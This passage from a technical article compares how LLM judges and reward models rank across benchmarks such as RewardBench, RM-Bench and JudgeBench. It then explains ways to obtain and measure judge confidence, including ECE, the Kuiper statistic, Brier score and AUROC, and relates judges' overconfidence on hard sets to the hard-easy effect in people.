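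Liu, Yao and colleagues also checked whether RM-Bench predicts how well a reward model trains a language model with PPO. The correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The experiment used only four reward models, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

### Where the order really does reverse

In the survey by You and colleagues, several judges clearly swap places between benchmarks.

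| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge-8B | 89.1% | 83.7% | 66.7% |
| Agentic Reward Model | 87.6% | 64.9% | 51.9% |
| Think-RM-7B | 86.0% | 73.9% | 64.6% |
| Multi-Agent Verification | 82.9% | 66.9% | 44.8% |
| RRM-7B | 82.2% | 70.4% | 67.0% |
| RM-R1-7B | 80.1% | 72.4% | 67.7% |
| VerifiAgent | 68.9% | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Themis-7B | 52.0% | 50.2% | 51.1% |

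The Agentic Reward Model, which adds automatic checks to ArmoRM's scores, leads the reasoning judge RM-R1 by 7.5 points on RewardBench. It trails RM-R1 by 15.8 points on JudgeBench, where RM-R1 scores higher in all four categories.

The two judges' scores aren't directly comparable, because You and colleagues copied RM-R1's scores from another paper and ran the Agentic Reward Model themselves. On RewardBench, the Agentic Reward Model's 87.6% is an average over all pairs, while RM-R1's 80.1% is an average of four section scores. Averaged the same way as RM-R1, the Agentic Reward Model would score 85.1%. Their JudgeBench scores also come from different sets, of 620 and 350 pairs. Even after these corrections, both gaps are more than four standard errors, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain the reversal.

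Reversals also appear among reward models that output only a score. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared Skywork's older 27-billion-parameter reward model with a newer one with 0.6 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Older model, 27 billion | Newer model, 0.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| RewardBench 2 | 75.3% | 61.3% |
| RM-Bench | 67.6% | 74.4% |
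| JudgeBench | 66.5% | 67.6% |

The older model leads by 9 points on RewardBench and is nearly tied on JudgeBench. RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench were both designed to be harder than RewardBench, but the older model leads by 14 points on RewardBench 2 and trails by almost 7 on RM-Bench. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain which model does better.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues found the same inconsistency across 31 open reward models. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, the average on newer benchmarks sometimes rose, fell or stayed the same. They also report that 16 of the 20 best models on RewardBench share a base model or were trained on very similar data. Many of the top entries may therefore be variations on one model, and small differences between them may not mean much.

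### What does written reasoning add?

Whether reasoning helps a judge depends on the judge and the task. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with and without reasoning, showing each pair of responses in both orders.

| Section | 0.6 billion, off → on | 1.7 billion, off → on | 4 billion, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
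| Chat | 64.0% → 83.0% | 86.5% → 93.0% | 95.1% → 96.1% |
| Chat Hard | 44.5% → 46.6% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% |
| Safety | 47.8% → 48.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 84.2% → 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 51.5% → 70.3% | 65.8% → 86.9% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

With reasoning, the smallest model gains 19 points on Chat and almost nothing on Chat Hard, while the largest gains 1 point on Chat and 19 on Chat Hard. The largest model already did well on Chat without reasoning, and Chat Hard was still too hard for the smallest model even with it. The choice of test set therefore determines whether reasoning appears to help the smallest or the largest model more.

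How much reasoning helps also depends on the subject. For the largest model, it removed 83% of the errors in the Reasoning section, 47% in Chat Hard and about 20% in Chat and Safety. A judge can't work out which requests its developers want refused by thinking longer, just as it couldn't supply missing facts that way on JudgeBench. Safety scores improved more when the prompt included written criteria. With those criteria and no reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 95.3%.

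Jayarao and colleagues did not use JudgeBench, but two other studies allow a rough comparison. Radharapu and colleagues let Qwen-32B reason before its verdict, while Nandakishore limited what seems to be the same model to 64 tokens. On RewardBench, accuracy was 93.8% with reasoning and 86.8% without it. On JudgeBench, it was 79.7% and 61.5%. The error rate was about half as high with reasoning on both sets, although the gain in accuracy was 18 points on JudgeBench and 7 on RewardBench. The two studies used different prompts and answer formats, and Nandakishore scored only 70% of the pairs, so this only hints that reasoning helped equally on both sets.

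Longer reasoning may also explain why some judges score about the same on RewardBench but differ on other test sets. Qian and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with Self-Taught-Eval, a specialised judge of the same size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.9% on RewardBench and Self-Taught-Eval scored 90.5%. On RM-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 led by 85.2% to 74.6%. It also led by 4 points on JudgeBench, but that is only about one and a half standard errors with 620 pairs.

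### Hard questions or a hard format?

A benchmark can be hard because its errors are difficult to find or because its scoring rules make points difficult to earn. Nandakishore's results let us separate these two causes for RewardBench 2, because the study scored the same answers both in the usual four-answer format and in pairs, with the right answer set against each wrong one.

Skywork-Reward-V2-8B scores 97.6% on RewardBench, 95.0% on RewardBench 2 when answers are compared in pairs, and 87.6% in the four-answer format. Its score falls 2.6 points with the new questions and another 7.4 with the four-answer format. The format also accounts for 70% to 80% of the total drop for the two Qwen judges. RewardBench 2 therefore looks much harder than RewardBench largely because judges must pick the one right answer out of four.

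Much of the format's effect comes from the lower chance of guessing correctly. If we again assume that a judge gets some answers right without guessing and guesses the rest at random, this first share is 65% for Qwen3-32B on the pairs and 64% in the four-answer form, so the new format is barely harder for it by this measure. For Skywork's model, the share falls from 90% to 83%, so the new format is still somewhat harder for it after accounting for guessing.

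Cubing a judge's pairwise accuracy mispredicts its four-answer score, especially for weaker judges, even though the right answer has to beat three wrong ones.

| Judge | Accuracy on pairs | Pairwise accuracy cubed | Actual four-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 95.0% | 85.7% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7% | 56.6% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 43.6% | 67.5% |
| CLM | 59.3% | 20.9% | 35.1% |
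| Random choice | 50.0% | 12.5% | 25.0% |

Cubing assumes independent comparisons, but as on RewardMATH, they all involve the same right answer. The last row shows the mistake most clearly. Suppose a reward model gives all four answers random scores. The right answer beats the first wrong answer half the time. When it does, its score is probably fairly high, so its chance of also beating the second is 2/3. If it has beaten both, its chance of beating the third is 3/4:

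$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{3}{4} = \frac{1}{4}$$

Real prompts vary in difficulty, which adds another source of dependence. A judge that interprets a question correctly will usually reject all three wrong answers, while one that misinterprets it may accept several.

If a reward model gives each answer a fixed score, its pairwise accuracy determines only a range for its four-answer score. Skywork's model is 95.0% accurate on pairs, so with three comparisons per prompt, it gets an average of 0.15 comparisons wrong per prompt. If each error falls on a different prompt, the model fails 15% of the prompts and scores 85%. If it gets all three comparisons wrong whenever it gets any wrong, it fails 5% and scores 95%. Its actual four-answer score is 87.6%, near the bottom of this range, so when it fails, usually only one wrong answer has scored higher than the right one.

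Both-order grading also lowers scores more on a hard set. In tests by Qian and colleagues, it lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by 16 points on JudgeBench but only 5 on RewardBench, where contradictory verdicts are rarer. A difference in grading may explain why Liu, Zeng and colleagues list J1-Llama-8B at 42.0% on JudgeBench while Radharapu and colleagues measured 54.9%, even though the two papers differ by only about a point on RewardBench.

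### Is difficulty the real cause?

RewardBench and JudgeBench differ in several ways besides difficulty, and any of them could change which judge leads. JudgeBench has no chat or safety sections, its labels all depend on a known final answer, and the same model wrote both answers in each pair. Developers may also have trained on RewardBench's data, and Wu and colleagues say that RewardBench favours reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4.

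Subject can matter even for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which does well on almost every test. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests whether judges can rank answers by how well they follow instructions. This judge's rankings had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with the correct order, which means it ordered about 57% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties. Having to rank several answers may also have lowered the result.

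Radharapu and colleagues' accuracy table allows a better test because it also includes PPE, a collection of pairs with human votes in one part and checkable answers in the other. We can therefore compare J1-Llama-70B and Qwen-32B on four sets that differ in both difficulty and subject.

| Type of set | Higher accuracy | Lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a known answer | PPE maths: 86.9% and 95.6% | JudgeBench: 66.9% and 79.7% |
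| Mixed tasks or human preferences | RewardBench: 94.4% and 93.8% | PPE human votes: 66.5% and 67.2% |

Each cell lists J1-Llama-70B first. Qwen-32B leads by about 9 and 13 points in the top row, and the two judges are practically tied in the bottom row. Difficulty does not explain this pattern, because the gaps would then be large in the right-hand column and small in the left-hand one. Qwen-32B is clearly ahead on the PPE maths pairs, which are fairly easy for both judges, but the two score almost the same on the human votes, which are hard to predict. Qwen-32B is probably much better at mathematics and exam questions and about equally good at predicting what people like. The difference in prompts cannot easily explain the pattern either, since it was the same for all four sets.

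To isolate difficulty, we need to compare tests that are otherwise as similar as possible. RM-Bench does this for misleading style, and the two forms of RewardBench 2 do it for format. For content, the closest comparison is between two parts of PPE that both use multiple-choice academic questions, one from MMLU-Pro and the other from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. The same four models wrote the answers for both parts, and the labels come from an answer key. The eight judges averaged 73% on the MMLU-Pro pairs and 63% on the GPQA pairs.

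| Judge | MMLU-Pro pairs | GPQA pairs |
|---|---|---|
| J1-Qwen-32B | 85.4% | 70.7% |
| Qwen-32B | 84.9% | 72.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.1% | 71.1% |
| J1-Llama-70B | 79.4% | 65.6% |
| Llama-70B | 75.0% | 62.4% |
| J1-Llama-8B | 65.4% | 56.0% |
| Llama-8B | 58.9% | 54.8% |
| Llama Scout | 55.5% | 53.2% |

The order is almost the same on both sets. Only the top three judges change places, and on GPQA they are within 1.6 points of each other. The gaps between judges change more. Llama-70B's lead over Llama-8B shrinks from 16 points to 8, and the gain from training Llama-8B as a judge shrinks from 6.5 points to about 1. Qwen-32B's lead over J1-Llama-70B grows slightly, from 5.5 points to 6.7. In this comparison, harder questions mostly bring weak judges closer to chance.

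Eight judges from a few model families are a small sample, and GPQA covers fewer subjects than MMLU-Pro. A cleaner test would split the questions in one subject into easy and hard halves, based on how often models unrelated to the judges solve them, and compare the same judges on both halves. Using unrelated models would avoid the penalty that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet seem to have received on JudgeBench pairs made from their own responses.

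## How is a judge's confidence obtained and measured?

Accuracy describes a judge's verdicts overall, but anyone acting on a single verdict also needs to know how likely it is to be right. If each verdict had a reliable confidence score, a developer could accept the high-confidence ones and send the rest to a stronger judge or a person. RewardBench and JudgeBench do not require judges to give confidence scores, so researchers have to add a way to obtain them. Model developers rarely report how well their models' confidence matches their accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the technical reports of nine recent model families and found no calibration results.

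### Five ways to get a confidence

| Method | Runs per verdict | Access needed | Labelled verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 1 | The judge's text | None |
| Agreement among runs | About 10 | The judge's text | None |
| Token probabilities | 1 | Probabilities of the output tokens | None |
| Score difference | 1 | A reward model's two scores | None |
| Linear probe | 1 | The judge's internal activations | A few thousand |

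The simplest method is to ask the judge for its confidence, which is then called verbalized confidence. Radharapu and colleagues prompted the judge to reason, give its verdict, and then add a number from 0 to 100 for how likely the verdict is to be correct. This adds only a few tokens, but the numbers tend to be high and round. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give a confidence close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

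The wording of the prompt can change the confidence a judge reports. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tested a prompt that warned judges they had been overconfident in the past. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judged whether single texts were faithful to their sources, and the warning reduced their average calibration error by about 4 percentage points. However, a warning could do this just by lowering every confidence score, which would not help identify the wrong verdicts.

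Multi-sample confidence comes from running the judge several times, with some randomness in its output, and counting the verdicts. If eight of ten runs pick answer A, A gets a confidence of 0.8. Self-consistency sets the confidence in a verdict to the share of runs that agree with it, while majority vote also replaces the verdict with the most common one. Radharapu and colleagues tried 5 to 30 runs and settled on ten, which makes this method take about ten times as much computation as the others. Agreement also measures stability more directly than correctness. If a judge has a stable position bias, as Qwen 3 8B does, its runs can agree even when the bias has decided the verdict.

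A third method uses the probabilities that a language model computes for each possible next token. When the judge is about to write "A" or "B", it has a raw score, or logit, for each. Putting the two logits into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of reward scores gives the probability of each letter, and the confidence is the larger of the two. This takes almost no extra computation, but many companies do not release the probabilities. According to Hsiao, Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, Google withdrew them starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations. The probabilities may also be uninformative when the judge reasons before giving its verdict. The judge has usually named the winner in its reasoning by then, so the verdict token can have a probability near 1 even if the reasoning was shaky.

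For a reward model, the Bradley–Terry probability of the higher-scoring answer can serve as the confidence, though it refers to the preferences in the training data, which may not match a benchmark's labels. The formula also needs two answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, applied a similar formula to single scores from Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model and got an average probability of 0.90 for answers of which only 47% were correct. Such a mismatch is unsurprising, because adding 5 to every score would push these single-answer probabilities close to 1 without changing the differences between scores. After a correction based on 100 labelled pairs, the same reward model was fairly well calibrated on JudgeBench.

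A linear probe ignores the judge's text and reads its internal activations, the thousands of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token. Radharapu and colleagues took the activations for the last token at a middle layer and calculated

$$\text{confidence} = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

where the $h$ values are the activations and the $w$ values and $b$ are learned. They cut off any result below 0 or above 1. To learn the weights, they used 4,000 verdicts on PPE pairs, half with checkable answers and half with human votes, and minimised the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome. Their prompt also told the judge to express any doubts in its reasoning, which may have given the probe more to work with. The probe needs only one run, but it works only for people who have the model's weights, and a retrained judge may need a new probe.

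### Temperature scaling

Developers can also correct a confidence afterwards. In temperature scaling, they take verdicts that they know to be right or wrong and choose the number $T$ that best fits the confidences to the outcomes. For a choice between two answers, a confidence $c$ then becomes

$$c' = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-c}{c}\right)^{1/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.85 becomes 0.70. Values of $T$ above 1 move confidences towards 0.5, and values below 1 move them away from it. No confidence crosses 0.5, so the judge still prefers the same answer, and the most confident verdicts remain the most confident. (The temperature that controls randomness in repeated runs is a separate setting, and it can change verdicts.) Ten runs that all agree produce a confidence of exactly 1, which temperature scaling does not change.

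Agnihotri and Kapoor used Platt scaling, a related correction with a second parameter that can shift all the confidences up or down. Their judge answers the question "Is this answer correct?", and the correction lowers a 60% confidence in "yes" to 47%. This changes the verdict to "no", which temperature scaling cannot do.

### The signed gap and ECE

In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Lane (2025) counted 82 ways to measure calibration. A small example shows how the most common ones work. Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts, seven of them right, and two methods each supply a confidence for each verdict.

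| Verdict | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Stated number | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Agreement among runs | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The signed gap is the mean confidence minus the accuracy. A positive gap means the judge is overconfident on average. The stated confidences average 0.90 and the accuracy is 0.70, so their gap is +0.20. The agreement figures average 0.70, so their gap is zero. Confidence can still be far off on individual verdicts when the gap is zero, because overconfidence on some verdicts can cancel out underconfidence on others.

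The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces this cancelling by sorting the verdicts into groups with similar confidence. If group $m$ has $n_m$ of the $n$ verdicts, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{mean confidence}_m\bigr|$$

All five verdicts with a stated confidence of 0.95 are correct, so the error is 0.05. Only two of the five at 0.85 are correct, so the error is 0.45. Each group has half the verdicts, so the ECE is the average of these errors, 0.25. For the agreement method, four of the five verdicts at 0.8 and three of the five at 0.6 are correct, so the ECE is zero.

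The ECE depends on how wide the groups are. Radharapu and colleagues used groups 0.1 wide, which would put 0.85 and 0.95 in separate groups. With groups 0.2 wide, both values fall in the group from 0.8 to 1.0, and the ECE of the stated numbers drops to 0.20. Very narrow groups can instead make the ECE too high. A perfectly calibrated judge that always says 0.8 should have an ECE of 0. But if every verdict had its own group, the error would be 0.2 for each right verdict and 0.8 for each wrong one, and the ECE would be 0.32. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) warn in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* that analysts can choose groups that give the result they want, deliberately or not.

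ECE also depends on how verdicts are graded. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on JudgeBench and found an ECE of 0.39 for its stated confidence, 0.47 for agreement among ten runs and 0.45 for token probabilities. Its accuracy was about 50% with all three measures. The study's accuracies look like both-order scores, which count a pair as correct only if the judge picks the better response in both orders, because one judge scored only 20%, far below the 50% expected from guessing with one verdict per pair. If so, the study compared confidence in a single verdict with a test that required two correct verdicts. Norman and colleagues measured an accuracy of 66.7% for GPT-4o with one verdict per pair, and using that figure would lower the ECE of 0.47 to about 0.30. GPT-4o would still be badly overconfident, but a substantial part of the reported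 error would come from the grading rule.

### The Kuiper statistic

The Kuiper statistic avoids groups. It sorts the verdicts from least to most confident and keeps a running sum of the errors. If $c_j$ is the confidence of verdict $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_j-c_j) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{Kuiper} = \max_k C_k - \min_k C_k$$

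where $k$ runs from 0 to $n$ and $C_0 = 0$. The sum falls wherever the judge is overconfident and rises wherever it is underconfident. The statistic is therefore the largest total error over any unbroken range of confidence. For the stated numbers in the example, the sum falls to about −0.225 over the five verdicts at 0.85 and then recovers slightly.

Verdicts with equal confidence have no natural order, so Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues order them at random. With only ten verdicts, the agreement method's statistic can be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.20 depending on the order, even though both of its groups have exactly the right accuracy. The order matters less in larger sets, but chance still keeps the statistic above zero. For a perfectly calibrated judge that always states confidence $c$ on $n$ pairs, the statistic's expected value is about $1.6\sqrt{c(1-c)/n}$. With a confidence of 0.8 and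 the 620 pairs of JudgeBench, that is 0.026.

The Kuiper statistic doesn't require choosing groups, but its errors can be weighted. Radharapu and colleagues multiply each error by the judge's confidence, because a working system would mostly keep the confident verdicts. They still divide by the number of verdicts, whereas *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) divides by the sum of the weights. The divisor affects how the statistic treats overconfidence and underconfidence. The table compares an overconfident judge with an underconfident one, ignoring chance variation.

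| Judge | No weights | Weighted, divided by number of verdicts | Weighted, divided by sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0.9, right 50% of the time | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Always says 0.5, right 90% of the time | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Under the middle rule, the underconfident judge looks almost twice as good as the overconfident one. Radharapu and colleagues' paper gives this rule, but their results may not follow it. Multiplying errors by numbers below 1 should normally make the statistic smaller than the ECE, but many of their figures are larger. On the PPE pairs with known answers, for example, J1-Llama-8B's majority vote has a Kuiper statistic of 0.279 and an ECE of 0.261. Dividing by the sum of the weights would explain this.

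### The Brier score and AUROC

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(c_j-y_j)^2$$

For the stated numbers, the five right verdicts at 0.95 add 0.0025 each, the two right ones at 0.85 add 0.0225 each, and the three wrong ones add 0.7225 each. The total is 2.225, so the score is 0.223. The agreement method scores 0.200, and lower is better. (Agnihotri and Kapoor seem to add up the squared errors for both answers in a pair, which doubles the score.)

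When all verdicts in a group have the same confidence, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts. If $a$ is the overall accuracy, and $a_m$ and $c_m$ are the accuracy and confidence of group $m$, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(c_m-a_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(a_m-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

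Reliability measures calibration error, so despite its name, lower is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the judge's accuracy, and is 0.25 for a judge that is right half the time and 0.06 for one that is right 94% of the time. Brier scores from an easy set and a hard set are therefore not directly comparable.

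| Method | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.1025 | 0.0900 | 0.2100 | 0.2225 |
| Agreement among runs | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.2100 | 0.2000 |

The stated numbers have much better resolution, but their poor calibration more than cancels it out.

AUROC measures only whether right verdicts get higher confidence than wrong ones. It compares every right verdict with every wrong one and counts a tie as half:

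$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{comparisons the right verdict wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{number of right verdicts} \times \text{number of wrong verdicts}}$$

Pairing each of the seven right verdicts with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 comparisons. With the stated numbers, the right verdict has the higher confidence in 15 pairs and ties in 6. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 18/21, or 0.86. With the agreement method, the right verdict has the higher confidence in 8 pairs, ties in 10 and has the lower confidence in 3, so the AUROC is 13/21, or 0.62.

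### Why the measures can disagree

The table adds two methods for the same ten verdicts: temperature scaling the stated numbers with $T = 2$, and giving every verdict a confidence of 0.7.

| Method | Signed gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | +0.20 | 0.25 | 0.223 | 0.86 |
| Stated number, $T = 2$ | +0.06 | 0.25 | 0.184 | 0.86 |
| Agreement among runs | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 |
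| Always 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |

A judge whose confidence always equals its average accuracy is perfectly calibrated by the first two measures, but its confidence doesn't help find its errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, and Agnihotri and Kapoor, point this out as a weakness of ECE. Conversely, a judge whose confidence is 0.99 when it is right and 0.98 when it is wrong has a perfect AUROC of 1, even if it is wrong half the time.

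Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration measures for working systems. That seems right when someone reads the confidence number itself, since a person who sees 0.85 in the example would not expect the verdict to be wrong 60% of the time. But the order of the confidences matters more than their size when a developer can check only half of the verdicts by hand and has to accept the rest. Accepting the five with the highest stated numbers gives no errors, while accepting the five with the highest agreement gives one.

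Poor calibration is also easier to repair. In the example, temperature scaling moves the stated numbers from last place to first on Brier score. It barely changes their ECE, because it lowers the confidence of both groups when one was already too low. Replacing 0.95 with 1.0 and 0.85 with 0.4 would remove the calibration error and lower the Brier score to 0.12. Relabelling cannot improve on the agreement method's Brier score of 0.20, because its two groups barely differ in accuracy. A developer would need many more than ten labelled verdicts to estimate these corrections, and the corrections might not suit other questions.

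These measures also disagree about real judges. For gpt-oss-20b on JudgeBench, Radharapu and colleagues' linear probe had the best Kuiper statistic of four methods, at 0.060 against 0.074 for majority vote. Majority vote had the best ECE, at 0.100, while the probe was third at 0.126, about the same as the judge's stated confidence. Stated confidence had a slightly higher AUROC than the probe, 0.64 against 0.62, but that gap is too small to mean much with 620 pairs. The probe may look better on the Kuiper statistic because ECE adds up the errors in every group, while the Kuiper statistic counts only the worst continuous range. The extra weight on confident verdicts may also have helped the probe.

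*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a similar split when gpt-4.1-mini answered 50 difficult science questions. Agreement among runs correlated more strongly with correctness (0.31) than stated confidence did (0.21). But keeping only the answers with the highest stated confidence led to fewer errors, on average across different cut-offs, than keeping those with the highest agreement. With only 50 questions, either difference could be due to chance.

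## Why can an overconfident judge look well calibrated on an easy set?

If a judge gives nearly the same confidence to every verdict, its calibration depends mostly on how hard the test set is. It looks well calibrated on a set where its accuracy matches its usual confidence, and badly overconfident on a harder one. J1-Llama-8B, one of the judges that Radharapu and colleagues asked to state their confidence, behaves much like this.

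### The same confidence on two sets

| J1-Llama-8B, stated confidence | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.4% | 54.9% |
| ECE | 0.007 | 0.263 |
| Average confidence (inferred) | about 0.84 | about 0.81 |

The paper gives the accuracies and the ECEs but not the average confidences, so the last row is an inference. It relies on the fact that the ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. If $a_m$ and $c_m$ are the accuracy and average confidence of group $m$, and $a$ and $\bar{c}$ are the same figures for the whole set, then

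$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,|c_m-a_m| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(c_m-a_m)\Bigr| = |\bar{c}-a|$$

On RewardBench, the average confidence must therefore lie between 0.837 and 0.851. On JudgeBench, the inequality alone allows anything from 0.286 to 0.812. The average is 0.812 if the judge was overconfident in every group, as the Kuiper statistic suggests. Errors in opposite directions would normally make that statistic clearly smaller than the ECE, but at 0.274 it is not. The judge could hardly have been underconfident in every group, because its average confidence would then be about 0.29, which makes no sense for a choice between two answers.

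Accuracy therefore fell by almost 30 points between the two sets, while confidence fell by only about 3. The tiny ECE on RewardBench suggests that the judge's confidence hardly varied within that set. With about 3,000 pairs, even a perfectly calibrated judge would have an ECE of about 0.005 by chance if all its confidences fell into one group, and about 0.012 if they were spread evenly over five.

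Llama-8B, the model J1-Llama-8B was trained from, shows the same pattern. It was right on 74.3% of RewardBench pairs with an ECE of 0.038, and on 54.9% of JudgeBench pairs with an ECE of 0.188. Its average confidence was between 0.71 and 0.78 on RewardBench and about 0.74 on JudgeBench.

Training the model as a judge seems to have raised its confidence on JudgeBench from 0.74 to 0.81 without raising its accuracy there, so its expected calibration error (ECE) rose. On RewardBench, its accuracy rose by 10 points and its ECE fell. A developer who checked only RewardBench would have concluded that the training made the judge better calibrated.

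### How closely does confidence follow accuracy?

Results from two test sets could be misleading, but the same calculation works for the human votes and the five parts with checkable answers in PPE, the collection that Radharapu and colleagues also used.

| Set | Accuracy | ECE | Inferred average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE code | 53.7% | 0.300 | 0.84 |
| PPE instruction following | 54.5% | 0.219 | 0.76 |
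| JudgeBench | 54.9% | 0.263 | 0.81 |
| PPE science questions (GPQA) | 56.0% | 0.251 | 0.81 |
| PPE human votes | 60.5% | 0.188 | 0.79 |
| PPE academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | 65.4% | 0.177 | 0.83 |
| PPE maths | 71.6% | 0.124 | 0.84 |
| RewardBench | 84.4% | 0.007 | 0.84 |

J1-Llama-8B was almost as confident on the code pairs, where it was close to guessing, as on RewardBench. A straight line through the eight points rises by only about 1.5 points of confidence for every 10 points of accuracy. We can write such a line as

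$$\bar{c} = b + s\,(a-b) \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \bar{c}-a = (1-s)(b-a)$$

where $b$ is the accuracy at which the judge is neither over- nor underconfident on average, and $s$ shows how strongly its confidence follows accuracy. If $s$ is 1, confidence follows accuracy fully. If $s$ is 0, the judge's average confidence is the same on every set. For J1-Llama-8B, $s$ is about 0.15 and $b$ is about 0.85. RewardBench, with an accuracy of 84.4%, happens to be almost exactly where this judge's errors in confidence cancel out.

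The other judges' stated confidence did not match their accuracy on RewardBench quite so closely, but all eight judges in the study had a lower ECE there than on JudgeBench, averaging 0.04 on RewardBench and 0.15 on JudgeBench. Radharapu and colleagues write that stated confidence performs "deceptively well" on RewardBench because accuracy there is high.

If someone uses J1-Llama-8B only on pairs like those in RewardBench, a stated confidence of 0.84 is a fair estimate of how often the judge will be right. But good calibration on those pairs doesn't imply that the judge will lower its confidence on harder ones.

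### What difficulty does to each measure

A judge that always says 0.84 makes the effect of difficulty easy to calculate. The table ignores chance variation.

| Accuracy on the set | 95% | 84.4% | 70% | 54.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | −0.11 | 0.00 | +0.14 | +0.29 |
| ECE | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Brier score | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The ECE and the unweighted Kuiper statistic are both lowest where accuracy matches the fixed confidence, and both rise on easier and harder sets. The Brier score keeps improving as the set gets easier, so it is best on the 95% set, even though the confidence there is 11 points too low.

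The Brier score rises by 0.20 between the accuracies of RewardBench and JudgeBench, but poor calibration causes less than half of this. With a fixed confidence $c$, resolution is zero, which leaves only uncertainty and reliability:

$$\text{Brier} = a(1-a) + (c-a)^2$$

At 84.4% accuracy, the first term is 0.132 and the second is practically zero. At 54.9%, they are 0.248 and 0.085. The first term rises by 0.116 because the judge is wrong more often, and it would be just as high for a judge whose confidence was always 0.549, the correct value. The second term rises to 0.085 because the judge's confidence stays at 0.84. A judge whose confidence was always 0.5 would score 0.25 on any set, which is better than this judge's 0.33 on the harder set.

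AUROC is 0.5 on every set, so it is the only measure in the table that can reveal the problem from a single test set.

A single average can also hide hard questions inside an easy set. Suppose a judge is right on 98% of one half of a set and 70% of the other half, and always reports a confidence of 0.84. Its ECE is zero because all its verdicts fall into one confidence group, which is 84% accurate overall, even though the judge is overconfident on the harder half. RewardBench's sections differ in difficulty, so a low ECE for the whole benchmark does not guarantee a low ECE on Chat Hard.

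### The hard–easy effect in people

Psychologists found this pattern, which they call the hard–easy effect, in people long before anyone tested language models for it. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which people chose between two answers, for example whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. They then gave a probability between 0.5 and 1 that their choice was right, much as a judge does with a preference pair.

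Across 16 of these experiments, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 0.65 to 0.86. The two were strongly correlated (0.91), so people became less confident when the questions were harder, but their confidence fell by less than their accuracy.

In some comparisons, the researchers had sorted questions into hard and easy after seeing the answers, which could have created the effect artificially. So they gave a hard test to 48 new people and an easy one to 45 others, and got essentially the same result. Expertise made no visible difference once difficulty was equal. Psychology graduate students got 76% right on both psychology and general knowledge questions, and were about equally well calibrated on each.

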